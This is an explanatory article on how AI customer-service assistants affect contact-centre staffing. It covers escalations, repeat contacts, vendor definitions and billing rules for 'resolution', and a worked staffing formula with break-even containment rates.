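# Do AI customer-service chatbots reduce headcount, or shift work to escalations and repeat contacts?

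## How does a contact centre work, and where do AI assistants enter it?

A contact centre is the part of a company or public agency that answers customers by telephone, chat, e-mail or app. It grew out of the telephone call centre. In *Telephone Call Centers*, a standard tutorial from 2003, Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum put the pay of human agents at 60–70% of operating costs and cited an estimate of 1.55 million agents in the United States in 1999, more than 1.4% of private-sector employment. Most firms see the centre as a cost, so they have a strong incentive to shrink it. The newest way to do so is with an AI assistant, software that talks to customers directly. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can hold a conversation. Whether assistants reduce the number of people a centre needs depends on what happens to each contact after the assistant handles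 it.

### The path of one contact

A customer who cancelled a late food order and is still waiting for the refund first reaches a menu. On the phone this is a recorded voice with numbered options, and in an app it is usually a short list of common questions. Many contacts end there. According to Gans and colleagues, callers at many banks completed roughly 80% of calls in the menu, checking a balance or moving money between accounts without speaking to anyone. The split was similar at a large US bank in the early 2000s, whose records *Dynamic Scheduling of a Parallel-Server Queueing System* (2026) uses as test data. About 20% of its calls, or 55,000 to 65,000 a day, went on to human agents.

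A missing refund is harder to settle with a menu, so the customer moves on to the assistant, if the firm has one. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Meituan's food-delivery service Keeta, reproduces two refund chats from Saudi Arabia on 1 August 2026. In the first, the customer had cancelled because the driver was late and had waited over an hour for the money. The assistant looked up the order in the company's system but got no order number back. Keeta's rules then allowed it only to ask the customer to pick the order from a list, and the record stops there with the refund still unexplained. Keeta's reviewers judged this correct behaviour. In the second chat, the customer had paid for an order that the app never confirmed. The assistant looked up an older order from a different merchant and kept returning to it after the customer had corrected the mistake.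 After five and a half minutes, it sent the customer to a human agent without having checked the right order.

That transfer is an escalation. The customer may now wait in a queue, and some people give up. A first-line human agent then opens the customer's record, finds the order, checks whether the money went back and, if the rules permit, issues the refund. Much of this work follows a script too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how human agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, follow decision trees that set out replies and actions for common problems.

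Some cases go on to a specialist. In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) treat the first line as a "gatekeeper" that solves what it can and passes on the rest. They interviewed staff at BlackBeltHelp, which runs help desks for universities. Its employees and chatbots handle most requests and route a minority to experts at the university itself. In a "warm" transfer, the first human agent explains the case to the next one before leaving, whereas in a "cold" transfer the customer reaches the next person without that explanation. Customers surveyed for the paper preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. Transfers from chatbots have typically been cold, and have often forced the customer to start again.

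Newer systems, such as those covered in *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026), can summarise the conversation for the human agent before the handoff, so the customer has less to repeat. But a summary of the second Keeta chat would have been of limited use, because the assistant had mostly looked up information about the wrong order.

If the refund still doesn't arrive, the customer may write again, which is called a repeat contact. Repeat contacts are common even when human agents answer. In the Taobao data, which cover 680,676 chats from August 2024, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and human agents handled the great majority of those chats.

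### How managers decide how many people they need

Managers work out staffing from the volume of contacts, the handling time of each and a target for how long customers should wait. Handling time includes both talk time and the "wrap-up work" that follows, such as updating the customer's file, as defined in the data dictionary of *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of telephone access to the US food-assistance programme SNAP.

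Gans and colleagues give an example in which 2,850 calls arrive every half hour and each takes one minute. That makes 2,850 minutes of work, enough to fill the time of 95 people, since each can supply 30 minutes in half an hour. But calls arrive at random, so with only 95 people a queue would form whenever a few extra calls came in together, and nobody would have a spare minute to clear it. The centre therefore puts 100 people on the phones, who are busy 95% of the time. It employs 200, because each person spends only half the working day taking calls.

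The waiting-time target determines how much slack the centre needs. A common target is to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Planners use queueing formulas to turn the target into a number of people. When the work falls, the slack falls more slowly, so a centre that loses a tenth of its calls can release somewhat less than a tenth of the people on the phones. Koole and Li (2021), in *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning*, present the same effect as an economy of scale for large centres. Planners then add people to cover holidays, illness, meetings and training, which the trade calls "shrinkage". Chat complicates the calculation because one human agent usually handles two or three chats at once, so the length of a chat overstates the working time it took.

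Staff leave these jobs quickly. Gans and colleagues reported that annual turnover exceeded 50% in many centres in the early 2000s. Enterprise Connect's *Contact Center Tech Keeps Improving. So Why do Agents Keep Leaving?* cites a recent survey by the training organisation ICMI in which more than four in ten contact-centre organisations still put theirs above 50%. *Workload squeeze*, by the software vendor MaxContact, reports a lower average of 31.2% among 300 UK decision makers. At that rate, a centre with 1,000 employees that stopped hiring would have about 700 left after a year without dismissing anyone.

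Timing also makes a hiring freeze tempting. Recruiting and training a human agent can easily take three months or more, so managers must set next quarter's headcount before they know next quarter's volume. A manager who expects an assistant to take over part of the work can stop recruiting before knowing whether it will. If the work comes back to human agents, the centre will be short-staffed for at least as long as it takes to train new ones.

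Firms can also shrink through outsourcing. Many send part of their volume to an outsourcer, a company that runs contact centres for other firms, often in a country with lower wages. They decide at regular intervals how much to send. The outsourcer usually has to meet agreed service targets, and *Performance Evaluation of Small Call Centres in a Transient Regime* (2024) describes meeting them with as few staff as possible as a reasonable objective. When the client sends fewer calls, the outsourcer cuts jobs and the client's own headcount stays the same. Gig work has a similar effect. Taobao's customer service used about 38,000 workers in 2024, and those in the study were independent remote workers paid per chat. Fewer chats would reduce their pay without any layoffs.

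Layoff counts are therefore a poor measure of an assistant's effect on staffing. A firm can truthfully report that it dismissed nobody because of AI while the number of people answering its customers falls by a third. It can also attribute a fall to AI when a hiring freeze or moving work abroad contributed more.

### Three uses of AI

People use "AI in customer service" for at least three different things, and they affect staffing in different ways.

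The oldest type is the scripted system, meaning the phone menu and the rule-based chatbot. Someone writes every path in advance, and the customer picks one by pressing a key or typing something the software recognises. Before Alibaba introduced its assistant, a chatbot of this kind sorted Taobao's enquiries by type and passed those it could not resolve to human agents. Scripted systems do remove contacts from human agents, as the banks' 80% figure illustrates, but mostly simple and standard ones.

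An AI assistant conducts the conversation itself. It can handle more varied phrasing than a scripted bot and keep track of the subject across follow-up questions. Alibaba developed one in May 2024 for standardised problems. In a trial that August, fewer than 10% of chats qualified, and each of those had a human agent assigned to watch it and take over if it went wrong. That system is now old. By October 2026, Keeta was running assistants across seven regions, and Jiang and colleagues had written that software of this kind resolves "a substantial share of customer-service conversations end to end".

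Agent-assist tools find relevant product terms or suggest replies while the customer talks, and the human agent decides what to send. Wang and colleagues distinguish these tools, with which people "remain the primary decision makers and communicators", from AI assistants, which do the front-line work themselves. An agent-assist tool can shorten a contact but still needs a person for every one, whereas an AI assistant can, in principle, handle a contact with no human time.

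How often it does so depends heavily on which systems the firm has connected it to. An assistant that can only answer questions can explain the refund policy and how long refunds normally take, but it cannot check whether a particular customer's refund went through or send the money. That is enough for someone asking about the policy, but the customer who has been waiting for an hour will probably need a person. An assistant connected to order and account systems can look up the order, check its status and issue a refund or some compensation, within limits set by the firm. Keeta's assistant does all of this, but in the first of its two chats the lookup returned nothing, and while that lasted the assistant could do little more than one with no connection.

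The firm also influences how readily an assistant hands customers to human agents. When Jiang and colleagues trained their model on corrected examples of its own mistakes, one training method produced a version that escalated almost immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. The version trained with the method they adopted passed 94.1%. The number of escalations therefore depends on choices about training and rules as well as on how hard the customers' problems are.

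### Two claims about where the work goes

Many managers expect AI to replace some human agents. They reason that staffing depends on the number of contacts and the time each takes, so if software handles enough contacts from start to finish, fewer agents are needed. *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025), by the research and advisory firm Gartner, reports that over 80% of organisations in an autumn 2025 survey of 321 customer-service leaders expected to reduce their number of human agents. The following spring, Gartner (2026) found that 31% of leaders had made AI-driven layoffs on the front line or planned to by early 2027. Actual cuts have lagged behind expectations, with only 21% of leaders in a later Gartner survey saying they had reduced human agents because of AI (Gibson, *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, 2026).

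The mechanism is sound within limits, but its precedent, phone menus, gives reason for caution. US call-centre employment was growing by more than 8% a year around 1999, even though menus already completed most calls at many banks. In 2021, Koole and Li considered chatbots and better websites and saw no evidence that the market was shrinking. This may be partly because easy self-service creates contacts: some people who check a balance by phone every week would presumably not queue to ask a person for it. Where that happens, completing a contact with software does not reduce agents' work. The 1999 and 2021 observations predate assistants, which can do far more than a menu, so they show only that automation and hiring can rise together.

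The opposing claim is that much of the work returns. Some customers escalate, and the human agent may have to start the case again. Others leave the chat with the problem unsolved and make contact again, perhaps by phone, where nobody may connect the call with the earlier chat. If the assistant takes the quick questions, the remaining contacts take longer on average, so agents' workload falls by a smaller proportion than the number of contacts they handle. Gans and colleagues made the general point about phone menus two decades ago. Removing some calls changes the average handling time of the rest, so a manager has to include both the lower call volume and the new handling time in the staffing calculation before estimating any saving.

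Headcount also depends on what the firm does with the time the assistant frees. In the mathematical model of Dada and colleagues, a firm chooses how many human agents to employ, how far to train a chatbot and how long human agents should persist with a problem before passing it on. In some of the cases they compute, adding the chatbot does not reduce staffing, because the best policy is to let human agents spend longer with each customer, which improves service. Since this is only a model, and its chatbot can make only cold transfers, it cannot show how often real firms choose this course. It does show that unchanged headcount does not prove the assistant failed.

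In MaxContact's UK survey, 52.6% of respondents reported a rising workload for human agents, up from 42% in 2024. Workloads could be rising because software leaves agents the harder cases, or because of staff shortages or more customers.

A chatbot can reduce human work while shifting some of it to escalations and repeat contacts. Suppose an assistant ends sixty of every hundred refund chats without a transfer, but ten of those sixty customers come back a few days later to ask a person where the money is. The assistant has still removed a good deal of human work, but less than sixty chats' worth, and the saving is smaller still if the forty transferred chats now take longer than they used to. With other numbers, the saving could be nearly complete or close to nothing. The argument is therefore about proportions, which differ between firms and kinds of problem and need to be measured.

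## What do deflection, containment and resolution rates count?

Most of the success rates firms publish for their assistants come from the assistants' own chat logs. The same log can yield a low or high rate, because chats can end in several ways and firms differ on which endings they count as a success.

### Seven figures from one log

In an invented example, a firm's assistant handles 1,000 chats in a week. It transfers 350 to human agents and keeps the other 650. Of those 650 customers, 250 confirm that the problem is solved, and 220 get an answer and leave without replying. The remaining 180 give up, either before the assistant has answered or after telling it that the answer is wrong. Within seven days, 130 of the 650 contact the firm again about the same issue.

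| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Invented firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Chats that end without a transfer to a human agent | All chats the assistant takes | 650 / 1,000 = 65% |
| Assumed resolution | Chats in which the customer confirms a solution, or gets an answer and leaves without asking for more | All chats the assistant takes | 470 / 1,000 = 47% |
| Confirmed resolution | Chats in which the customer says the problem is solved | All chats the assistant takes | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |
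| Repeat contact | Contained chats whose customer makes contact again about the same issue within a set time | All contained chats | 130 / 650 = 20% |
| Contained without return | Contained chats with no repeat contact | All chats the assistant takes | 520 / 1,000 = 52% |
| First-contact resolution | Issues that a single contact solves | All issues that customers raise | Depends on how the 350 transferred chats ended |
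| Deflection | Contacts that would have reached a human agent but did not | Contacts that would have reached a human agent if there were no assistant | Not in the log |

The firm could truthfully describe its assistant with 65%, 52%, 47% or 25%. If every confirmation is genuine and everyone who gave up still had the problem, the assistant solved between 25% and 47% of the cases, depending on what happened to the 220 who left in silence. (Sellers often use "assumed resolution" for those silent exits alone. The rate in the table adds the confirmed ones, since sellers charge for both.)

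The 52% isn't a resolution rate, because it includes customers who gave up. Since 180 customers gave up and only 130 people came back, at least 50 of the 520 "successes" are people who gave up and never returned. Some of them may have gone to a competitor.

Changing the denominator also changes the rate. Microsoft, whose Copilot Studio lets firms build their own assistants, calculates the resolution rate over "engaged" sessions only, which are those that trigger a topic the firm has customised or end in an escalation. Salesforce, which runs an assistant on its own help site, separately counts customers who ask for a person straight away. This is useful because those transfers are little evidence of the assistant's ability. But if 100 of the invented firm's 350 transfers were of this kind and the firm left them out of the calculation, its containment rate would rise from 65% to 72%.

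Firms also define "resolution" differently. On Salesforce's help site, a resolution is any interaction that ends without a handoff to a human, which is the same as containment. The company tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately. The help-desk product Re:amaze uses the same definition to bill its clients. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, requires that the assistant give a complete answer, that nobody hand the case to a person or open a work item for it, and that a language model judge the issue resolved. The vendor Fini notes in its glossary that no standards body publishes a benchmark for the resolution rate. Assistants with resolution rates of 70% at one firm and 50% at another may therefore be equally good.

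### What counts as a resolution on the invoice

Some software companies now charge per resolution, so they have had to define the term exactly. Their definitions matter most when a customer stops replying. For example, a customer might exchange a couple of messages with the assistant about a missing refund, read that refunds take three to five days, and close the window.

Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 for a chat in which the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more. Intercom's pricing page calls this an assumed resolution. The charge stands even if the answer frustrated the customer, unless the software detects the frustration and escalates. For clients that run the assistant inside another company's help-desk software, Fin assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence following the last answer. It doesn't charge if the assistant's last message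 was a clarifying question, such as which order the customer meant. If the customer later returns to the same conversation, Fin removes the charge. The charge would presumably stay if the customer phoned or started a new chat instead.

The rule for phone calls is looser. Fin charges $1.99 if a call ends for any reason after the caller has received one answer, unless the caller asks for a person or hangs up during a transfer. A call cut off by lost signal after the first answer therefore counts as a resolution.

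Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, an assistant it announced in June 2026. Prasad Raje, the company's head of product for the service, gave Martin the formal rule for *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A case counts as resolved if the customer and the assistant exchanged at least two turns of messages, the customer's last feedback was not explicitly negative, and either the chat ended without an escalation or the last feedback was explicitly positive. If the customer gives no feedback and doesn't ask for a person, the case counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone.

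So Salesforce would also charge for the refund customer. When Martin asked about people who close the tab and go to a competitor, Raje defended the rule by saying "we have no visibility into why or what they do next". Salesforce's announcement had promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but the rule protects the client only when the customer shows they are unhappy before leaving. In its analytics, Salesforce labels sessions that time out as "abandoned", according to the training page *Monitor agent metrics and scores*. It could therefore bill a session as a resolution while the client's dashboard counts it as abandoned.

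Fin and Salesforce differ in how they count customers who leave mid-conversation. If the assistant asks for an order number and the customer leaves, Fin records an abandoned chat. Under Salesforce's rule, the same chat would count as a resolution once the time ran out, if the exchange was long enough. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin in September 2026, so it now owns both definitions.

Zendesk, another large seller, adds a check. Its *About automated resolutions for AI agents* (early 2026 version) describes a language model that reads each conversation and judges whether the assistant satisfied the request. The check runs after 72 hours of inactivity in the standard chat product and, by default, two hours after the first message in the advanced one. It should catch chats in which the assistant didn't address the customer's request, but the model sees only the text. For example, it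 would probably pass "Refunds take three to five days" as a relevant, complete answer whether or not the money ever arrived.

Zendesk changed its reported rate in May 2026. Until then the numerator included only chats that had passed this check, now called "verified resolutions". According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), it now also includes "contained resolutions", which are requests the assistant handled without human involvement or follow-up but without the extra confirmation. The denominator stayed the same. If the invented firm used Zendesk and its 470 assumed resolutions passed the check, its automated resolution rate could have risen from 47% to as much as 65% without any change in the chats. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions, so the rate on a client's dashboard is now higher than the share it pays for. Zendesk also recalculated up to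 two years of past data, which keeps the dashboard consistent but means that a figure a firm published in 2025 can't be compared with one from late 2026.

The rules for e-mail have a different weakness. Zendesk could count an automatic reply with suggested articles as a resolution if the customer clicked on an article and neither the customer nor staff replied within 72 hours. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one client reported checking 100 tickets and finding that the assistant had not resolved about 30% of them. The client blamed busy seasons, when staff take longer than 72 hours to answer. This is one client's complaint, but the mechanism is plausible, because a support team that replied slowly enough would raise its own automation rate.

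A paid outcome can also involve a full human contact. Fin charges for a "procedure handoff", in which the assistant works through steps the client has set up and then, as planned, passes the customer to a person. These handoffs may well shorten the human agent's work, and Fin leaves them out of its resolution rate, but a person still has to handle the contact. According to Intercom's page, if a customer asks for a person and then goes silent when the assistant tries to collect some details first, the conversation still counts as resolved and the client pays.

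These counting rules need not reflect bad faith. Billing requires a rule that both sides can apply to the conversation record within the billing period, without calling customers, so the rule has to include an assumption about whether customers who stop replying had their problems solved. The consultant Bill Staikos, quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, asks who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up, reopens the issue or escalates later. Info-Tech Research Group's *Salesforce is putting deflection era customer service on notice* advises buyers to settle their own definition before signing, using repeat contacts, completed tasks and later correction work. The resulting count will usually be lower than the invoice implies, and is the relevant one for staffing.

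### What the log leaves out

Even a firm that doesn't count a customer's silence as a resolution will overestimate the work its assistant saves if it relies on the chat log alone.

Customers who come back after a failed chat often choose another channel, such as the phone. Zendesk counts one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. If half of the invented firm's 130 returning customers phone and the firm searches only its chat records, it finds 65 returns, and its "contained without return" rate rises from 52% to 58.5%. To find the rest, the firm has to match customers across its phone, e-mail and chat systems, and then decide whether each later contact was about the same issue.

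The length of the window for counting repeat contacts matters about as much. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, tested an assistant for a referral programme at the company T-Tech. Among customers who got the older scripted bot, 25.6% made contact again within 24 hours, 34.1% within 48 hours and 42.7% within five days. A firm that stops counting after one day would therefore find only about 60% of the repeat contacts it would find in five. Some problems need an even longer window, because a customer told to wait three to five days for a refund has no reason to complain on day two. Very long windows overcount, because they include unrelated new questions.

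A return rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The invented firm's 20% is not by itself evidence of a poor assistant, since the Taobao rate was more than twice as high with human agents answering most of the chats.

The containment rate also depends on which contacts the assistant handles. A firm normally starts its assistant on the simplest questions, as Alibaba did. If the assistant handles a tenth of the chats and contains 80% of them, it has contained 8% of the total. When the firm later adds harder questions, the containment rate will probably fall while the assistant saves more work. A manager whose target is the rate therefore has a reason to keep the assistant on simple questions.

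Deflection rates are hardest to correct for people who would never have contacted a human agent. Microsoft defines deflection as the percentage of requests completed by self-service "that live representatives would otherwise handle". Logs don't record what would have happened without the assistant, so firms substitute something they can count. Microsoft acknowledges that each organisation calculates deflection differently, with some looking only at escalations and others including abandoned sessions.

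Like phone menus, assistants attract questions that people would otherwise have looked up on the website, asked a colleague or dropped. Tableau, a Salesforce subsidiary, reported a resolution rate of nearly 80% for the assistant on Salesforce's help site, while support cases there fell by 5% and site traffic rose by 2%. Other things changed at the same time, so the assistant may have prevented more cases than the 5% suggests. Still, the small fall in cases is hard to reconcile with the resolution rate unless a large share of the resolved chats would never have become support cases.

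Microsoft puts the typical cost of a human-handled call at $5 to $10 and the cost of an assistant session that resolves a request at about 50 cents. Multiplying the difference by the number of contained chats overstates the savings, because it counts a saved phone call even when someone would otherwise have typed the question into a search engine.

### Counting human work against a comparison group

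To measure how an assistant affects staffing, a firm should compare groups of customers instead of counting chats. It randomly selects some customers to have no assistant but the same phone menu and help pages as everybody else. For a month or more, it counts every contact from each group that reaches a human agent, through any channel, and adds up the handling time. It then divides both totals by the number of customers in the group, including those who never got in touch.

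Most of the earlier difficulties then disappear. Transfers and return calls both count because a human agent spends time on them, so no one has to decide whether a return call concerns the old issue or a new one. Random selection gives both groups about the same mix of easy and hard problems. Idle questions to the assistant don't add to the human contacts in either group.

Suppose the invented firm's 1,000 chats came from a group of 10,000 customers, and all 130 returning customers reached a human agent. Adding the 350 transfers gives 480 human contacts. If another 10,000 customers without the assistant made 800 human contacts, the assistant cut them by 40%. If they made only 500, the cut was 4%. The chat log would be the same in both cases, with 65% containment.

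The measure should include working minutes because contacts differ so much in length. In an eight-day randomised test at T-Tech, the share of conversations closed without a human agent was 63.3% with the scripted bot and 80.8% with the new assistant. The share that needed a human agent fell by nearly half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but human agents' time per customer fell by only 30.4%. The most likely reason is that the conversations still reaching agents took longer on average.

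An earlier T-Tech trial compared several versions of the assistant, with about 3,800 customers in each group. A version trained to imitate human agents' reply templates closed 78.6% of conversations and cut human agents' time by 11.0%. The version the developers eventually chose closed 84.4% and cut agents' time by 28.6%. Some of the difference may be chance, but the chosen version's closure rate was only about six points higher, while its reduction in agents' time was more than twice as large. Stoianov and colleagues tracked repeat contacts separately for a similar reason, writing that "closure does not necessarily mean resolution".

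A test's result depends on what the comparison group receives. T-Tech's comparison group had the old bot, which already closed 63.3% of conversations, so the test measured the gain from replacing one automated system with a better one, and the new assistant does not deserve credit for the full 80.8%. That gain is the relevant figure for the many firms that already have a bot. To learn what automation as a whole saves, a firm needs a comparison group with no assistant of any kind. Managers may resist this because those customers take up human agents' time, but it is feasible, and a large firm would need only a few per cent of its customers in the group. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised field test of a sales assistant, included shoppers who had no assistant and compared complaints per 1,000 visitors, so that people who never opened a chat counted as well.

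A customer who gives up for good takes up no staff time, so an assistant that wears people down would score very well on this measure. The firm therefore also has to check whether the problem was solved, for instance by looking up whether the refund went out, and compare complaints between the groups. Customer ratings are a weaker check because they cover only people who answer the survey.

The two groups also usually share one queue for human agents. If the assistant takes work off that queue, customers without the assistant get through faster too, and fewer of them hang up and call again. Their contacts then no longer exactly match what would happen if the assistant were switched off for everyone. The distortion is small when few customers have the assistant and grows as more get it. A firm can therefore get a more accurate estimate by running the comparison early, before it has rolled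 out the assistant widely and let human agents go.

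## How much must an assistant resolve before fewer agents are needed?

Managers usually have to plan next year's staffing before a comparison test can measure how much human work the assistant saves. Until then, they can estimate the saving from six numbers.

### From contacts to working minutes

Without an assistant, agents' workload is the number of contacts, V, times the handling time of each, h. A firm with 100,000 contacts a month at eight minutes each has 800,000 minutes of work a month.

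The firm then lets an assistant take a share e of the contacts. The other V(1−e) go straight to human agents and still need h minutes each. The assistant contains a share c of the Ve contacts it takes (its containment rate) and escalates the other Ve(1−c). A share r of the contained customers come back later and reach a human agent, which adds Vecr contacts. Escalations and returns total Ve(1−c+cr) = Ve(1−c(1−r)).

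These contacts tend to take longer than they would have if the customer had gone to a person at once. The human agent has to read the chat or repeat its questions, and sometimes has to correct what the assistant told the customer. If the extra time is a share d of normal handling time, each contact takes h(1+d) minutes. Adding the two groups gives the total human working time, H:

H = V·h·[(1−e) + e(1+d)(1−c(1−r))]

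The return rate r should count only the returns that a human agent would have prevented, because a firm's V already includes the ordinary repeats that occur when human agents answer. To measure r, a firm needs a comparison group, as Alibaba had in its trial. If the assistant solves problems more reliably than human agents do, r is negative.

Suppose the assistant takes 60% of contacts and handles 65% of those without an agent. Of the contacts it handles alone, 15% lead to an extra repeat contact, and each one it passes to an agent takes 25% longer. All four figures are invented.

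| Contacts | Number | Minutes each | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a human agent | 40,000 | 8 | 320,000 |
| Escalated by the assistant | 21,000 | 10 | 210,000 |
| Contained, but the customer returns | 5,850 | 10 | 58,500 |
| Contained for good | 33,150 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with the assistant | 100,000 | | 588,500 |

Human work falls from 800,000 minutes to 588,500, or by about 26%, although the assistant contained 39% of all contacts. Returning customers account for about six points of that 13-point gap. The other seven come from the two extra minutes agents spent on each of the 26,850 contacts that reached them after a failed chat.

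Better handoffs can therefore save as much as a better assistant. If the firm removed the extra two minutes, for example by giving human agents an accurate summary and the right order record, the saving would rise from 26% to 33%. Raising the containment rate from 65% to 75% would produce almost the same saving.

### Where the assistant starts to add work

Each contact that the assistant permanently resolves saves h minutes, and each one that still reaches a person adds d·h minutes. In the example, a success saves eight minutes and a failure adds two, so one success offsets four failures. The assistant breaks even when it resolves one contact in five.

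In general, the assistant saves nothing when (1+d)(1−c(1−r)) equals 1, which gives

c(1−r) = d/(1+d)

With d at 25%, the right-hand side is 20%. With r at 15%, the containment rate must therefore be at least 0.20/0.85, or about 24%. Below that rate, the assistant leaves human agents with more work than they had before. The condition does not depend on the share e, so sending more contacts to such an assistant adds even more work.

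| Extra time on a failed contact (d) | Share the assistant must settle for good | Containment rate needed if r = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 11% |
| 25% | 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 33% | 39% |
| 100% | 50% | 59% |

These thresholds are low. An assistant with a containment rate near 65% passes them, though it saves only a little if failed chats double the handling time. Most assistants with access to order and account systems probably save some human work, so it is more useful to debate how much.

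Even when the average containment rate is above the break-even point, there may be a kind of contact that the assistant should not take. Suppose the 60,000 contacts in the example consist of 45,000 order questions, of which the assistant contains 80%, and 15,000 billing disputes, of which it contains 20%. The overall rate is still 65%. But 20% is below the break-even point, so the disputes take human agents 124,500 minutes after passing through the assistant, compared with 120,000 without it. If the firm sends the disputes straight to people, the saving rises slightly, from 26.4% to 27%, even though the assistant handles fewer contacts.

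Firms don't know these rates in advance for each kind of problem. *Learning When to Automate* (2026), a mathematical study of chatbot-first service, models a platform that must decide how much to rely on the chatbot and where to put its limited human staff while it is still learning how well each performs.

The rates also change as firms extend their assistants. At BlackBeltHelp, the help-desk company whose staff Dada and colleagues interviewed, developers train a chatbot on the most frequent requests first and add rarer and more complex ones later. Dada and colleagues therefore assume that the cost of training rises at an increasing rate with the chatbot's success rate. For an assistant built this way, the average containment rate is weak evidence of how well it will handle the next kind of contact the firm plans to add.

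### Why the remaining contacts take longer

After a firm introduces an assistant, its human agents' average handling time usually rises. Failed chats are one cause, and the extra time d measures their effect. The average also rises because the assistant now handles the quick contacts, even if each remaining contact takes as long as before.

The formula uses one handling time, h, for every contact, so it doesn't account for this change in the mix. Suppose the 33,150 contacts that the assistant settles for good would have taken human agents only five minutes each. Since the average over all 100,000 is eight minutes, the other 66,850 must take about 9.5 minutes on average. The two extra minutes on each failed chat raise that average by 0.8 minutes, to 10.3.

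Managers would see their average rise from 8 to 10.3 minutes. Roughly 1.5 minutes of the increase come from the mix, which a better handoff can't change. Only the remaining 0.8 minutes result from the assistant's failures.

The assistant now removes 33,150 five-minute contacts, or 165,750 minutes of work, but failed chats add 53,700 minutes. The net saving is 14% of the original work, compared with 26% when all contacts were equally long. A firm whose assistant handles mostly short questions will therefore overestimate the saving if it multiplies contained contacts by its overall average handling time.

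The T-Tech test fits this pattern, since its totals imply that the conversations that still reached a person took about a third longer on average. The totals don't show how much of that increase came from harder cases and how much from failed chats.

A randomised comparison on a single kind of problem, such as missing refunds, would help to separate the two. It has to cover every customer in both groups, because the assistant solves the easier refunds and escalates the harder ones.

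The mix effect should shrink as assistants improve. Resolving a twelve-minute refund case saves agents more time than answering a question about opening hours, so later gains in containment may save a firm more time than the first ones did.

### Contacts caused by an earlier failure

Service managers call contacts "failure demand" when they happen because an earlier attempt to solve the problem failed, such as when a customer writes again about a refund that never arrived. An assistant or a human agent creates failure demand by telling a customer to wait five days for a refund nobody has issued.

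In the formula, r covers the failure demand that the assistant adds, and V includes the failure demand that already existed, which may be large. If every Taobao chat, including the repeats, has a 43% chance of leading to another, each original problem produces about 1.75 contacts, or 1/(1−0.43). Cutting that chance to 33% would reduce contacts per problem to about 1.5 and total volume by 15%.

A cut of that size is more than half of the saving in the worked example, and a firm could make it without an assistant by issuing refunds on time. But customers also write again when nothing has failed, to send a photograph the firm requested or to check on a delivery, so Taobao would probably gain less than 15% from fixing that many failures.

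The assistant's own failures also create more work when one repeat contact leads to another. The worked example counted one human contact for each extra return. If a returning customer is as likely as a Taobao customer to need yet another conversation, 15% extra returns produce about 26% extra contacts, and the saving falls from 26% to about 21%.

Assistants could also reduce failure demand. An assistant with access to the account may detect that a refund failed and reissue it in the first conversation, whereas a hurried human agent might have told the customer to wait. This would make r negative, and the assistant would then save more work than its containment rate suggests, provided its failed chats didn't add too much time.

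### Does easier contact bring more contacts?

The example so far holds V at 100,000, but volume may rise because an assistant answers immediately at any hour, and customers may start writing in about small problems they used to put up with. If contacts of every kind rise by 10%, the saving falls from 26% to about 19%, and the break-even containment rate rises from 24% to about 38%. If the extra 10,000 contacts all go to the assistant, the saving falls to about 21%. With equal growth in every kind of contact, volume would have to rise by 36% to cancel the whole saving.

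There is good evidence that this can happen, though it comes from an earlier technology. Companies expected websites to replace phone calls, and several studies measured whether they did.

Kumar and Telang (2012), in *Does the Web Reduce Customer Service Cost?*, studied a large US health insurer that had given its customers a web portal. They used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in phone calls between customers who used the portal and those who did not, and found that portal use led to 14% more calls.

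The researchers think people phoned because the portal showed them a lot about their policies and claims that they didn't understand. Calls about clear, easy-to-find information fell by 29%, but calls about ambiguous information rose substantially.

*An Information Stock Model of Customer Behavior in Multichannel Customer Support Services*, a related paper on a US health insurer, models each customer as having a stock of information. The stock falls when they file a claim and rises when they get an answer to a question, and its level affects whether they contact the firm. On this account, a channel that answers only part of a question leaves the customer with a reason to ask again.

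Banks had a similar experience. In *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, Campbell and Frei (2009) followed customers of a large US bank who enrolled in online banking during 2006. They matched 40,027 people who used the service with 40,027 similar people who signed up but never used it, and compared how the two groups' behaviour changed. The table gives their results for heavy users, those with above-median online activity.

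| Channel | Change in heavy users' transactions, relative to matched non-users | Bank's cost per transaction (branch = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | +9% | 1.00 |
| Call centre with human agents | +4% | 0.94 |
| Cash machine | −10% | 0.31 |
| Automated phone line | −59% | 0.18 |
| Online | From none to about ten a month | 0.09 |

Online banking mostly replaced another kind of self-service, the automated phone line. Total transactions rose by 28%, and the estimated cost of serving a heavy user rose by about 18%. The cost rose largely because ten cheap online transactions a month together cost more than the automated calls they replaced. Nine in ten online transactions were customers looking at their accounts.

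The 4% rise in calls to human agents is weak evidence. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for things like the number of accounts. In the raw figures, calls rose by 0.04 a month in both groups, from 0.31 to 0.35 for heavy users and from 0.18 to 0.22 for matched non-users. It is safer to conclude that online banking had little effect on calls to human agents, which was still a disappointment for a bank that had promoted it to cut costs.

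*The Impact of E-Visits on Visit Frequencies and Patient Health* found a similar effect in medicine. In data from 2008 to 2013 on nearly 100,000 patients of a large US healthcare system, e-visits (online consultations) triggered about 6% more office visits, and physicians took on 15% fewer new patients each month. The comparison with assistants is loose because physicians have to answer e-visits themselves.

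None of these studies randomly assigned people to the new channel. People who start using a bank's website may have been about to use the bank more anyway, and matching can't fully rule that out. Kumar and Telang's result held in several checks for this kind of selection.

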